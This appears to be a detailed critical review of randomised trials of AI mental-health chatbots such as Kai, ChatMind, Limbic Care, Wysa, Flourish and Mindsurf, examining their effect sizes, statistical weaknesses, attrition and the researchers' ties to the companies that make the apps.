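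In the second paper, Kai was ahead on depression by 0.65 points after 12 weeks (interval 0.01 to 1.30). This difference was not significant under the stricter threshold the researchers had set to guard against chance findings across five outcomes. After another three months the difference was 0.86 points, with an interval that included zero. These results don't show that the two treatments are equally good for depression, because the researchers did not set a non-inferiority margin.

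Anxiety in the therapy groups rose from 7.47 to 8.65, almost exactly as it did on the waiting list. But compared with the waiting list, the therapy lowered depression by 1.25 points (0.61 to 1.90) and raised wellbeing by 3.28 points (0.21 to 6.36).

Students attended 10.3 of the 12 weekly sessions on average, so poor attendance does not explain the weak result. The psychologists also delivered more than 90% of the planned content. Each session lasted 90 minutes, so the average student received about 15 hours of therapy. Published estimates of time spent with Kai come to roughly 17 hours.

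The group format was a bigger disadvantage. Each group had about 20 students, so if they shared the time equally, each could speak for at most about four and a half minutes per session. The programme combined CBT with acceptance and commitment therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy, mindfulness, positive psychology and work on group dynamics. Kai drew on a similar mixture, but could choose exercises to suit each student and offer them when the student was anxious. Some students also found it hard to travel to group sessions at fixed times.

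The trial was a fair test of Kai against a large weekly class that a university might realistically offer, but it is weak evidence of how Kai compares with individual therapy or with a small group following a treatment designed for anxiety. Shoshani told HCPLive that the anxiety result should be interpreted cautiously and that she would not describe AI as "better than therapy".

The second paper's analysis also treats the scores of students in the same therapy group as independent. Those scores tend to be alike, because the students share a psychologist and influence one another, so the results look more precise than they are. If scores within a group had a correlation of just 0.05, the uncertainty about the average for group therapy would be about 40% larger. Kai's advantage for anxiety would still be clear, but its advantage for life satisfaction after 12 weeks would be borderline.

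The trial protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), describes a second, more demanding comparison in which 164 students would receive Kai, weekly individual counselling or a place on a waiting list. The public registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), listed only the April 2026 paper under results when the researchers last updated it that month.

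Other trials comparing chatbots with human-led treatment are inconclusive. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared CBT delivered by AI with CBT from peer counsellors, and neither was significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot appeared no worse than clinician-led group CBT for depression. That trial reported no significance tests, and Woebot used scripted replies.

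### Use and attrition

All the students assigned to Kai were active in the first week, 83% in week four, 72% in week eight and 61% in week twelve. On average they sent 18.6 messages a week and used Kai three days a week, the minimum the researchers had recommended.

ReachMD reports that students spent an average of 83 minutes a week with Kai, but this figure seems to have been estimated from word counts. In the second paper, the minutes for the whole group, the loneliest students and the least lonely students all equal the number of words they wrote divided by 20. The apparent match with the hours of group therapy is therefore only rough.

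The second paper reports scores for every student after 12 weeks, including the many who had stopped using Kai. Either all the students completed the questionnaires or the researchers estimated the missing scores, as planned in the protocol. Three months later, the researchers had answers from 213 of 329 Kai users, 210 of 324 students in group therapy and 206 of 324 on the waiting list. Each group had lost 35% or 36% of its students. Because the losses were so similar, they are less likely to have seriously distorted the results, though students may have left the three groups for different reasons. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, rightly calls the attrition substantial. It makes the three-month results less certain than those at 12 weeks.

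Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted. They may have needed it less, or some may still have needed treatment but felt that Kai was enough, which would be worrying. Their answers to this question don't show which explanation is right.

### Whether the alliance explains the improvement

Students rated Kai on 15 questions about warmth, empathy and professionalism, adapted from a scale for judging counsellors. Their ratings were similar to those that students in group therapy gave their psychologists. This is a better comparison than Therabot's because the trial randomly assigned students to the chatbot or to group therapy. But a psychologist shared among 20 people has little chance to bond with each of them. The questions also focus more on the counsellor's qualities than on agreement about the goals of treatment,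 and such agreement is part of what therapists usually mean by an alliance.

Shoshani and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates whether one thing affects another through a third. They proposed that students who felt a stronger alliance would send more messages, and that sending more messages would reduce their symptoms.

Each link has a standardised coefficient, which gives the expected change in standard deviations when the earlier variable rises by one standard deviation. The link from alliance to use was 0.31 (0.16 to 0.43), and the link from use to symptoms was −0.58 (−0.69 to −0.46). Multiplying them gives the indirect path:

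0.31 × (−0.58) = −0.18

A student whose alliance rating was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have symptoms 0.18 standard deviations lower, through heavier use. The April paper's abstract gives −0.58 as the coefficient for alliance, but ReachMD gives it as the coefficient for use. ReachMD is probably right, because only its version yields the published indirect effect of −0.18.

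These figures describe a pattern among Kai users and cannot establish its cause. The researchers randomly assigned students to Kai, but did not control how much they used or liked it. Motivation may have led some students to send more messages, rate Kai more highly and recover faster. Feeling better could also have led students to keep using Kai and to rate it more highly. According to the registration, they rated the alliance at three months, when they also completed the symptom questionnaires.

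The researchers had listed this hypothesis in the registration, so they are less likely to have searched the data for a favourable pattern, but the other explanations are still possible. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral version of the same chatbot and check whether the warm version led to both a stronger alliance and greater improvement.

The finding on loneliness is firmer, because the researchers measured loneliness before treatment and could compare the randomised groups at each level. Kai's advantage over the waiting list for anxiety was 2.92 points among lonelier students and 1.14 among less lonely ones. Group therapy also reduced anxiety more among lonelier students, so the pattern is not unique to chatbots.

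### Registration and ties to the company

Shoshani is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the product. The registration calls the trial self-funded, and the press release says the university ran it in collaboration with Kai.ai. Neither document mentions her post at the company, nor does Reichman University's *Participant Information Sheet*, which told students what the trial involved.

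An assistant with no link to the company carried out the randomisation, and the analysts did not know which group was which. These precautions protect against biased assignment and analysis, but not against choosing a comparison treatment that favours the product, so the company tie matters most for the comparison with group therapy. Kai's publicity relies on that comparison. For example, an announcement on PR Newswire cites greater improvements than with face-to-face group therapy.

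The researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, although the April paper gives its start date as 1 April. No student could have finished the 12 weeks by 12 May, so the researchers did not choose the outcomes after seeing the main results. However, the registration lists six primary outcomes, and the published abstract omits one of them, substance use, which the researchers had predicted Kai would reduce.

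## Therapy chatbots against ChatGPT, written exercises and usual waiting

The Therabot and Kai trials tested whole products, so they cannot show how much the therapeutic design contributed. Any fluent chatbot might have helped as much, and so might the same exercises on paper. To find out, researchers can give the comparison group an ordinary chatbot or a workbook. The difference between groups is then likely to be smaller than with a waiting list, so the trial needs more participants. Only one such trial so far has been large enough to give a fairly clear answer.

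### ChatMind against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared an app called ChatMind with the ChatGPT app and with no chatbot. ChatMind delivers solution-focused brief therapy, which concentrates on what the client wants to change and on finding a small step towards it. Generative AI writes the replies, and the app's developers steer it with prompts and a set structure for each session.

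The ChatGPT group used the free version, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when a user reached the message limit. It had no special instructions, but the researchers asked participants to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The trial therefore compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with a general one that people used in the same way.

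The researchers enrolled 185 English-speaking adults and analysed 147: 44 with ChatMind, 60 with ChatGPT and 43 with no chatbot. According to the abstract, all 185 were randomised, but the methods section gives the number as 147. If the abstract is right, 38 people were assigned to a group but not analysed, which could have made the groups less comparable.

Participants did not need to have symptoms, and none were in psychiatric treatment. The researchers recruited partly through VOS, a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company, and most participants viewed AI therapy favourably. Everyone in the control group received ChatMind after the three-week study, so this group was in effect a waiting list.

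Both chatbot groups were supposed to complete nine sessions. In the ChatMind group 39% did so, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. ChatMind users needed a promotional code to get in, and some may have found its structured sessions repetitive. The researchers also measured completion differently, tracking ChatMind sessions through the app but relying on ChatGPT users to confirm their own each week. Between 35% and 40% of each group did not answer the final questionnaire. Older people and those less keen on AI were less likely to answer it.

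The table shows the differences between groups in how much scores changed, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean that symptoms fell further in the group named first. For wellbeing, positive numbers favour that group.

| | ChatMind minus no chatbot | ChatGPT minus no chatbot | ChatMind minus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −2.67 (−4.74 to −0.60) | −2.47 (−4.61 to −0.34) | −0.19 (−2.59 to 2.20) |
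| Depression and impairment (ODSIS, 0 to 20) | −1.13 (−2.94 to 0.68) | −0.54 (−2.25 to 1.17) | −0.59 (−2.29 to 1.12) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −1.98 (−4.39 to 0.43) | −1.41 (−3.68 to 0.85) | −0.57 (−2.83 to 1.70) |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, 0 to 25) | 0.64 (−1.35 to 2.64) | 1.02 (−0.86 to 2.90) | −0.38 (−2.26 to 1.50) |

Both chatbots improved PHQ-9 scores by about 2.5 points compared with no chatbot. The effect sizes were 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT, close to Kai's 0.39 against a waiting list. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on the ODSIS, a depression scale that also measures how much symptoms interfere with daily life.

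Even the PHQ-9 result for ChatMind is less secure than it looks, because Kuta and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. After they corrected for eight comparisons, the p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled it, to 0.09. The researchers had not planned to compare ChatGPT with no chatbot, and they did not correct that comparison for multiple testing.

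ChatMind and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any measure, but this does not show that they are equally good. The confidence interval for the difference in depression scores runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's. Since ChatGPT's estimated benefit was 2.47 points, ChatMind could be anywhere from about twice as effective as ChatGPT to barely effective.

To claim equivalence, the researchers would have needed to set a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lay within it. This interval would have extended beyond a margin of 2 points in both directions. Narrowing it to 1 point either side of the estimate would take nearly six times as many participants.

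The trial was not designed to compare the two chatbots. Kuta and colleagues calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect size of 1.24, a figure they took from a trial of solution-focused therapy delivered by people. Two chatbots that both hold sympathetic conversations are unlikely to differ by nearly that much. Detecting an effect size of 0.2 with 80% probability would take about 390 people in each group.

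ChatMind was slightly ahead on three of the four measures in the main analysis. Among people who completed their assigned sessions, ChatGPT was slightly ahead on both depression scales. Differences this small can easily change direction by chance. The trial offers no good evidence that ChatMind's therapeutic design improved on ChatGPT, but it could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

### GPT-4 with and without supportive instructions

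ChatMind and ChatGPT differ in many ways, including their interfaces and possibly their underlying models. A cleaner test gives two groups the same model and changes only its instructions, as Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues did in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025). They assigned 60 women in Afghanistan, 20 to each group, to GPT-4 with supportive instructions, GPT-4 without instructions or a waiting list. The women in the chatbot groups each had one hour-long conversation in January 2024.

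The researchers accepted women with moderate to poor wellbeing and moderate to low confidence in coping with problems. The women also had to be proficient in English and educated beyond high school, so they were far from typical of Afghan women. Many participants talked about work, education and the Taliban.

The supportive version had instructions to listen without judging, use simple language and avoid pushy questions or prompts to recall traumatic memories. When women told it they felt depressed, it expressed sympathy, praised them for reaching out and suggested professional help, then invited them to keep talking. GPT-4 without instructions replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and told them to speak to a professional or someone they trusted. That advice would have been hard to follow in a country that had about one psychiatrist for every 430,000 people in 2016.

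The women completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), which runs from 0 to 42, before the conversation and a week after it.

| Average HADS score | Before | One week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with supportive instructions | 19.65 | 17.05 | 2.60 lower |
| GPT-4 without instructions | 17.35 | 20.50 | 3.15 higher |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | 1.65 higher |

The change in the supportive group was 4.25 points better than on the waiting list (*d* = 0.74) and 5.75 points better than with uninstructed GPT-4 (*d* = 1.10). These are very large effects for one hour of conversation, and the starting scores probably inflated them. By chance, the supportive group began with the highest average and the uninstructed group with the lowest. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average, which alone would make the supportive group appear to improve and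 the uninstructed group to get worse.

Comparing only the final scores gives a smaller advantage over the waiting list, 3.15 points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 6.5). The interval just includes zero, so whether the result is statistically significant depends on the method of analysis.

The trial is even weaker evidence that GPT-4 without instructions did harm. Sahab and colleagues report a significant increase in that group's symptoms, which they suggest may be due to a lack of empathy. But the waiting-list group's scores also rose, and the two groups finished only 0.3 points apart. Their changes differed by 1.5 points, with an interval from about −2 to 5.

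A trial with 20 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.9 or more. Small trials therefore miss most real effects and tend to overestimate those they find to be significant. A few women having a good or bad week could have changed these results considerably.

A pilot of this size can show that a study is practical, and the researchers recruited women in a very difficult setting and kept them talking for nearly an hour. It also suggests that a few instructions can change how a chatbot comes across. Women rated the supportive version's responses as more empathic (12.0 against 7.4 on a scale from −24 to 24), although they felt equally understood by both versions. The trial can't reliably estimate the effect on symptoms or show whether any benefit lasted more than a week.

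The uninstructed version was also a poor stand-in for ChatGPT, because neither version had access to earlier messages in the same conversation. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the trial, discusses this limitation. The researchers had left out memory to protect the women's privacy and put them at ease, but its absence must have made an hour-long conversation disjointed. In the ChatMind trial, people used the ordinary ChatGPT app with a newer model, and their depression scores improved relative to the control group.

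Forty of the 60 women also took part in a study by Wang, Sahab and colleagues (2024), *Assessing the Impact of AI Conversational Agents on the Mental Health*, which compared three versions of GPT-4. Judging by the numbers, the two papers seem to share both chatbot groups. If so, agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

### Limbic Care against a digital workbook

Researchers can also test what conversation adds by giving everyone the same exercises and letting only one group discuss them with a chatbot. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run by Limbic, the London company that makes the app tested. The researchers recruited 540 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. All had symptoms of anxiety or depression, and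 none was in therapy. For six weeks, 322 were assigned to the app, Limbic Care, and 218 to a digital workbook.

An LLM generates most of Limbic Care's replies, but the program retrieves approved text when a user asks for specific information about therapy. Users can chat freely about their feelings, work through a CBT exercise from a prepared course, or start a guided session, in which the program discusses a problem and recommends a suitable exercise. Other software screens each message for signs of crisis, adjusts the LLM's instructions and checks its replies.

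The workbook covered the same course through text, pictures and blank boxes. Limbic's therapists produced it, based on materials used in England's National Health Service (NHS). A company has little incentive to make the alternative to its product appealing, and a more appealing workbook might have narrowed the gap in use between the two.

| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
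| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Change in anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.46 | −3.13 |
| Change in depression (PHQ-9) | −2.67 | −2.68 |

People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it. The researchers paid them for completing surveys but not for using either one. Weekly use fell from 20.6 to 5.2 minutes for the app and from 6.8 to 0.5 minutes for the workbook. About 10% of the workbook group printed it out, and the researchers could not track how much they used the paper copy.

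An hour of use in six weeks is still very little. The researchers had encouraged people to use their materials four times a week, or 24 times in total, but the average app user did so fewer than ten times. Therabot's users averaged more than six hours over eight weeks, although it sent them daily prompts for the first four weeks.

Symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the difference in improvement was 0.01 points for depression, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 points either way. For anxiety, the workbook group improved by 0.67 points more, with an interval from about −0.04 to 1.38, possibly because it started with slightly more anxiety and so had more room to improve.

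These results are much more informative than the lack of a significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT. The interval for depression includes only differences of less than one point in favour of either format, which are too small to matter to the average patient. McFadyen and colleagues also found that their data were about six times as likely if the two groups had improved equally as if they had differed. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, and only on people who had answered the final survey.

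The company changed its plans in two ways that affect how to read the results. Its protocol described a non-inferiority trial, but the published analysis tested whether the app was better than the workbook, which is harder to show, and did not show that it was better on symptoms. The other change was more favourable to the app. The researchers had planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but they could not tell which workbook exercises people had viewed, so they measured time spent instead. Discussing an exercise with a chatbot usually takes longer than reading it, so some of the extra minutes may not represent extra therapy.

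The trial also had no waiting list, so it cannot show that either format worked. McFadyen and colleagues argue that scores fell further than they typically do among people who are waiting, but waiting-list results vary too much for this comparison to be conclusive. In the Therabot trial, the waiting-list group's PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.63 points in four weeks, almost exactly as much as in both groups here, although those people probably started with more severe symptoms. In the Kai trial, the waiting-list group's scores rose.

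Safety results were similar for the app and the workbook. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported a new physical or mental health problem, and none was classed as serious. Users rated one conversation as harmful, but a therapist who reviewed it judged the chatbot's behaviour benign. The trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, so it provides little evidence about how the app would respond to them.

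### Whether more use leads to more improvement

People who use an app more tend to improve more, and developers often treat time spent with an app as a sign that it is working. *Evaluating the Potential and Pitfalls of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, a review, describes a 2018 evaluation of the chatbot Wysa in which mood improved more among heavy users than light users, with an effect size of 0.63. That study did not randomly assign people to groups, so the heavy users may have improved more because they were more motivated. The same could explain the similar pattern among Kai users.

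The Limbic trial is a better test because it assigned the more engaging format at random. The app group spent about 45 minutes longer with their materials on average, but their symptoms did not improve more. Within each group, however, anxiety and depression fell faster among people who used their materials more. If the researchers had looked only at that pattern, they might have concluded that increasing use would reduce symptoms.

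McFadyen and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the materials helped and that natural recovery was not the only reason scores fell, but motivation could also produce the same pattern in both groups. App users who completed more guided sessions also had larger falls in anxiety. The 94 app users who had tried guided sessions improved more in daily functioning than 90 active workbook users, but not in anxiety, depression or sleep. However, people had chosen whether to try these sessions, and the researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number. As they suggest, a future trial could randomise access to the sessions.

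An extra 45 minutes may have been too little to make a difference, or people may have got as much from reading an exercise as from discussing it. In the ChatMind trial, ChatGPT users reported completing more sessions but didn't improve more. That doesn't support the idea that more sessions bring more relief either, though the trial was too small to rule it out.

An app might also help people who soon stop using it. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested one with 1,964 Mexican women. Access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations over six months. Use was high in the first month but then declined, according to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI mental health therapists* (2026). The women may have learned something they could apply without the app. They also became more likely to seek psychotherapy,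 though this did not explain most of the benefit. The researchers call the app "AI-powered", which leaves open whether an LLM wrote its replies.

McFadyen and colleagues also argue that keeping people engaged is valuable in itself, because patients who stay engaged while waiting for treatment may be less likely to drop out. Their trial could not test this because its participants were not waiting for treatment.

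### Wysa for people waiting for NHS therapy

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that offered Wysa to patients waiting for treatment. Three London services had accepted them for NHS Talking Therapies, England's programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression.

The trial did not test an LLM chatbot, although its title refers to artificial intelligence. Wysa used language processing to interpret what patients wrote, then chose its replies from a fixed library. *Examining a brief web and longitudinal app-based intervention*, a study of Wysa in Singapore, describes a decision tree with scripts that clinicians had written and checked. OpenMind's *When Your Psychologist Is an AI* also says that Wysa used prepared replies and could not compose its own. The NHS patients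 used Wysa in 2022 and 2023, before it added generative AI.

The researchers planned to recruit 480 patients, enough to detect a difference of 2 points on the PHQ-9 even if a fifth of them dropped out. They screened 2,161 and invited 625, of whom 99 agreed to take part. They randomised 76, giving Wysa to about two-thirds of them. They lost 30 before the final measurement, which left 30 people with Wysa and 16 without it.

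Several things limited recruitment. Approvals took longer than expected, and the funder's end date cut the recruitment period from seven months to four and a half. The services received fewer referrals than they had predicted, and they saw many patients too quickly for those patients to be eligible. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts and anyone who scored above 15 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7.

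After 12 weeks, average depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Anxiety scores had fallen by 2.32 points with Wysa and 3.71 without it. Once the researchers allowed for starting scores, the Wysa group finished 0.28 points higher on the PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval from 2.82 lower to 3.37 higher).

This interval can't show that Wysa had no impact, because it includes benefits and harms larger than the 2 points Meinert and colleagues had considered meaningful. They describe it at one point as indicating no impact, but elsewhere say more cautiously that the sample was too small to determine the effect. The analysis also covered only those who stayed to the end, and the groups differed in ways that could matter. For example, the Wysa group had been waiting for an average of 87 days and the control group 43.

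Patients in both groups also started therapy during the trial, averaging nearly six NHS sessions. The trial therefore compared Wysa plus normal care with normal care alone, and that therapy could account for much of the improvement in both groups.

Of the 30 people given Wysa, 12 never used it. Use among the other 18 ranged from 20 to 1,180 messages. The researchers managed to interview only four patients, who liked having support while they waited but found the chatbot repetitive and predictable. An LLM might have held their attention better, though in the Limbic trial greater use of an LLM chatbot did not bring greater relief from symptoms.

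## Wellbeing apps for people who are not patients

The patients in the Wysa trial were already waiting for treatment, but developers also offer chatbots to people who have not sought any, in the hope of keeping them well. Two trials have tested LLM apps for this purpose. US students given an app called Flourish reported slightly more positive moods and a stronger sense of belonging after six weeks, but no less depression or anxiety. Mexican women given an app called Mindsurf improved on measures of both wellbeing and symptoms for six months, although most of them had substantial symptoms to begin with.

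### What prevention trials try to show

Prevention can mean stopping disorders before they develop, or raising wellbeing in the belief that people with more resilience and closer relationships will cope better later. To show that an app prevents depression, researchers have to follow people who are not depressed and count how many become depressed. A trial that measures only wellbeing after a few weeks cannot show whether the app prevents depression.

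Average effects in prevention trials are usually small because most participants would have stayed well anyway. For example, in a group of 100 students without an app, ten might become depressed during the term and each score 8 points higher on the PHQ-9. An app that protected five of those ten would be a remarkable success, but it would lower the group's average score by only 0.4 points, an effect size of about 0.07.

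Real programmes have produced effects of about this size. *Universal, school-based, interventions to improve emotional outcomes in children and young people*, a review of programmes offered to all pupils, found an average effect on anxiety of 0.09 across 40 studies. By contrast, *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* reports that digital treatments for people with a diagnosis had average effects of 0.57 to 1.18 compared with inactive controls. Healthy people have more room to improve on measures of wellbeing than on measures of symptoms, since someone with no symptoms can't score below zero on the PHQ-9 but can still feel closer to other people.

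Small effects require large trials. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect size of 0.5 requires about 63 people per group, and detecting one of 0.09 requires about 1,900. Most prevention studies have been far smaller than the second figure. The *Future Proofing Study*, a trial in Australian schools, cites a review in which the typical study had 209 participants, and notes that three much larger trials found no effect. *Why we need to pursue both universal and targeted prevention* found that programmes for whole populations reduced new cases of depression, but the effect disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies that used more robust diagnostic interviews.

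Trials of wellbeing apps can require many participants. HealthDay's *Digital therapy app improves mental health of college students* (2026) describes a trial of a CBT app in which researchers screened 39,194 students at 26 US universities and randomised 6,205 who had a disorder or were at high risk of one. The odds of having any disorder were 20% lower with the app after six weeks and 18% lower after two years. The app offered guided self-help rather than a chatbot, and many of the students already had a disorder, so the result combines treatment with prevention.

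### Flourish in three US colleges

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the Flourish app with 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a community college in California. About 79% were women. Students did not need to have symptoms, and they received course or research credit for completing surveys. For six weeks in autumn 2024, one group had the app while the other relied on existing college support and waited for access.

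Students talk to a chatbot called Sunnie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini during the trial. Several dozen prompts written by psychologists steer the chatbot, and it remembers earlier conversations. After a student reports a mood, Sunnie discusses it and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, giving someone a compliment or going for a walk. The language model guides some activities through conversation, while others are fixed, such as a breathing exercise with music and a timer. The app also awards badges and sends a weekly summary. The trial tested the whole app, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the other features.

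The table shows average changes over six weeks, calculated from the published scores. The effect sizes are based on the spread of scores at the start, and the p-values come from the researchers' own statistical model.

| | Flourish | Waiting list | Difference | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (0 to 36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | +1.72 | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| Negative mood (0 to 36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.933 |
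| Loneliness (3 to 9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.28 | 0.17 | 0.040 |
| Belonging on campus (0 to 10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | +0.40 | 0.19 | 0.032 |
| Closeness to the college (1 to 7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | +0.20 | 0.14 | 0.072 |
| Resilience (6 to 30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | +0.95 | 0.21 | 0.036 |
| Mindfulness (0 to 30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | +1.50 | 0.25 | 0.037 |
| Flourishing (8 to 56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | +0.96 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

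The flourishing scale covers purpose, relationships and engagement with life. On the measures of positive mood, students with the app felt calmer, and their cheerfulness did not decline as it did among students on the waiting list. Energy did not differ significantly between the groups. Much of the app's advantage in mood, and nearly all of its advantage in mindfulness, arose because students on the waiting list got worse as the term went on.

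The published coefficients look much smaller, at 0.22 for positive mood and 0.06 for belonging. Each seems to be half the difference between the groups per two-week step, so multiplying by six gives the difference over the whole trial. For positive mood, that is about 1.3 points, or an effect size of 0.20. This is lower than the figure in the table, probably because the model accounts differently for students who left the study.

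The trial also measured depression, anxiety, stress and students' confidence in their academic ability. None changed significantly, with p-values of 0.462 or higher. Cachia and colleagues suggest that healthy students had few symptoms to reduce and that the app was built to strengthen wellbeing. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. About 350 students answered the last survey, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations from final scores alone. Adjusting for starting scores raises that chance, but the trial would still probably have missed an effect of 0.1.

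The positive results are also statistically fragile. Six of the eight measures in the table reached significance, all with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. A strict correction for eight comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and none of the six would meet it. Chance probably doesn't explain all six, since it would produce fewer than one significant result on average if the measures were independent. But the same students rated themselves on every scale, so the results are not six separate confirmations.

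Students also knew whether they had the app, and the researchers acknowledge that general engagement or a wish to please could explain some of the gains. But if students had only been giving favourable answers, their negative moods would probably have improved too. In comments after week six, 58% of users who responded described better wellbeing, but these comments can't show how they would have felt without the app.

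### Use, attrition and company ties

The researchers asked students to use Flourish at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout. On average, students reported using it on 5.9 days in the first fortnight, 4.6 in the second and 5.5 in the third. These figures average about 2.7 days a week, fewer than the 3.49 days the paper gives as its main figure. Students typically used the app for 5 to 20 minutes a week. To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect usage data from the company's servers, so students copied the numbers from a log in the app.

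At week six, 74% of one group and 70% of the other were still answering surveys. Because the two groups lost similar shares of students, dropout is less likely to have seriously distorted the results, although only 320 of the 486 students completed all four surveys.

Cachia and Zhao work for and sit on the board of Flourish Science, which makes the app. A third author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. The remaining authors, who recruited students and collected the data, reported no conflicts. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and released their data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

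In May 2026 the company, Flourish Science, announced that large randomised trials had shown reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety. It did not name the trials, and this trial found no such reductions. *An AI-Powered Positive Psychology App for Student Well-Being* (Holland, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier two-week pilot with 59 students in eight classrooms. The pilot found an advantage in positive mood, but it was too small to add much evidence.

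### Mindsurf among women in Mexico

Mindsurf combines a chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessment questionnaires. *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico*, a copy of a public registration record, says LLMs power the chatbot. The record lists 4,000 participants, so it may cover more than the trial of 1,964 women published in 2026. But that trial's paper also describes a chatbot that retrieves approved CBT material and uses it to shape its replies, which is consistent with an LLM. Neither source names the model.

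Angelucci and colleagues recruited women aged 18 to 50 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements about emotional wellbeing. The women had low or middle incomes and scored at least 3 on the PHQ-4, the screening test also used in the Kai trial. They did not need a diagnosis, but 62% of survey responses in the comparison group showed at least moderate depression.

The researchers gave 983 women free access immediately and the other 981 after six months. The registration (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025, *Digital Mental Health Care*) lists four primary outcomes. The table shows the difference between the groups on each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts.

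| Mindsurf minus no access | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-8, 0 to 24) | −1.69 (−2.11 to −1.27) | −1.60 (−2.06 to −1.15) | −1.54 (−2.03 to −1.06) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −1.01 (−1.40 to −0.61) | −0.97 (−1.39 to −0.54) | −1.00 (−1.45 to −0.54) |
| Stress (PSS-4, 0 to 16) | −0.56 (−0.76 to −0.36) | −0.83 (−1.06 to −0.61) | −0.44 (−0.70 to −0.19) |
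| Wellbeing (WHO-5, 0 to 100) | 5.50 (4.17 to 6.84) | 5.68 (4.18 to 7.19) | 4.62 (2.94 to 6.30) |

The effect sizes were about 0.3 for depression and 0.2 for anxiety, which on average are too small for most women to notice. But 50% of women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. Severe depression also became less common, which is some reassurance about safety. Angelucci and colleagues compare the effect on depression to Therabot's, which they report as 1.5 points, but the Therabot trial reported a difference of 3.5.

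Women with access also felt less isolated and more in control of their lives, each by about 0.2 standard deviations. They slept about ten minutes longer a night. The share who had seen a therapist in the previous month rose by 5 percentage points from 15%, whereas students given Kai became less likely to say they would seek therapy.

Use fell quickly. In *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), a summary for the research institute RFBerlin, Angelucci and colleagues report that 82% of the women used Mindsurf in the first week and 22% at three months. By week 26, the share was 10%. After three months, the researchers randomly extended access for half of the group. Those women used the app for an average of 242 minutes in total, 68 minutes more than the others, but had no better symptoms. Most women had already stopped using the app before the extension, so this result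 is little evidence of whether using it more in the first weeks helps.

Angelucci and colleagues think the gains lasted because women had learned habits they could continue without the app, such as breathing exercises and regular bedtimes. Women with access to the app did report more of these habits. But better sleep can result from feeling less depressed as well as cause it, so the trial can't confirm this explanation.

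Expectation could also have contributed, as in any trial with a waiting list. In response to weekly messages, the women chose a happy, neutral or sad face. After one week, those with access were already 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy one, which is very early for new habits to have made much difference. To test whether women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers told a random subset the main hypothesis. This did not increase the apparent benefit.

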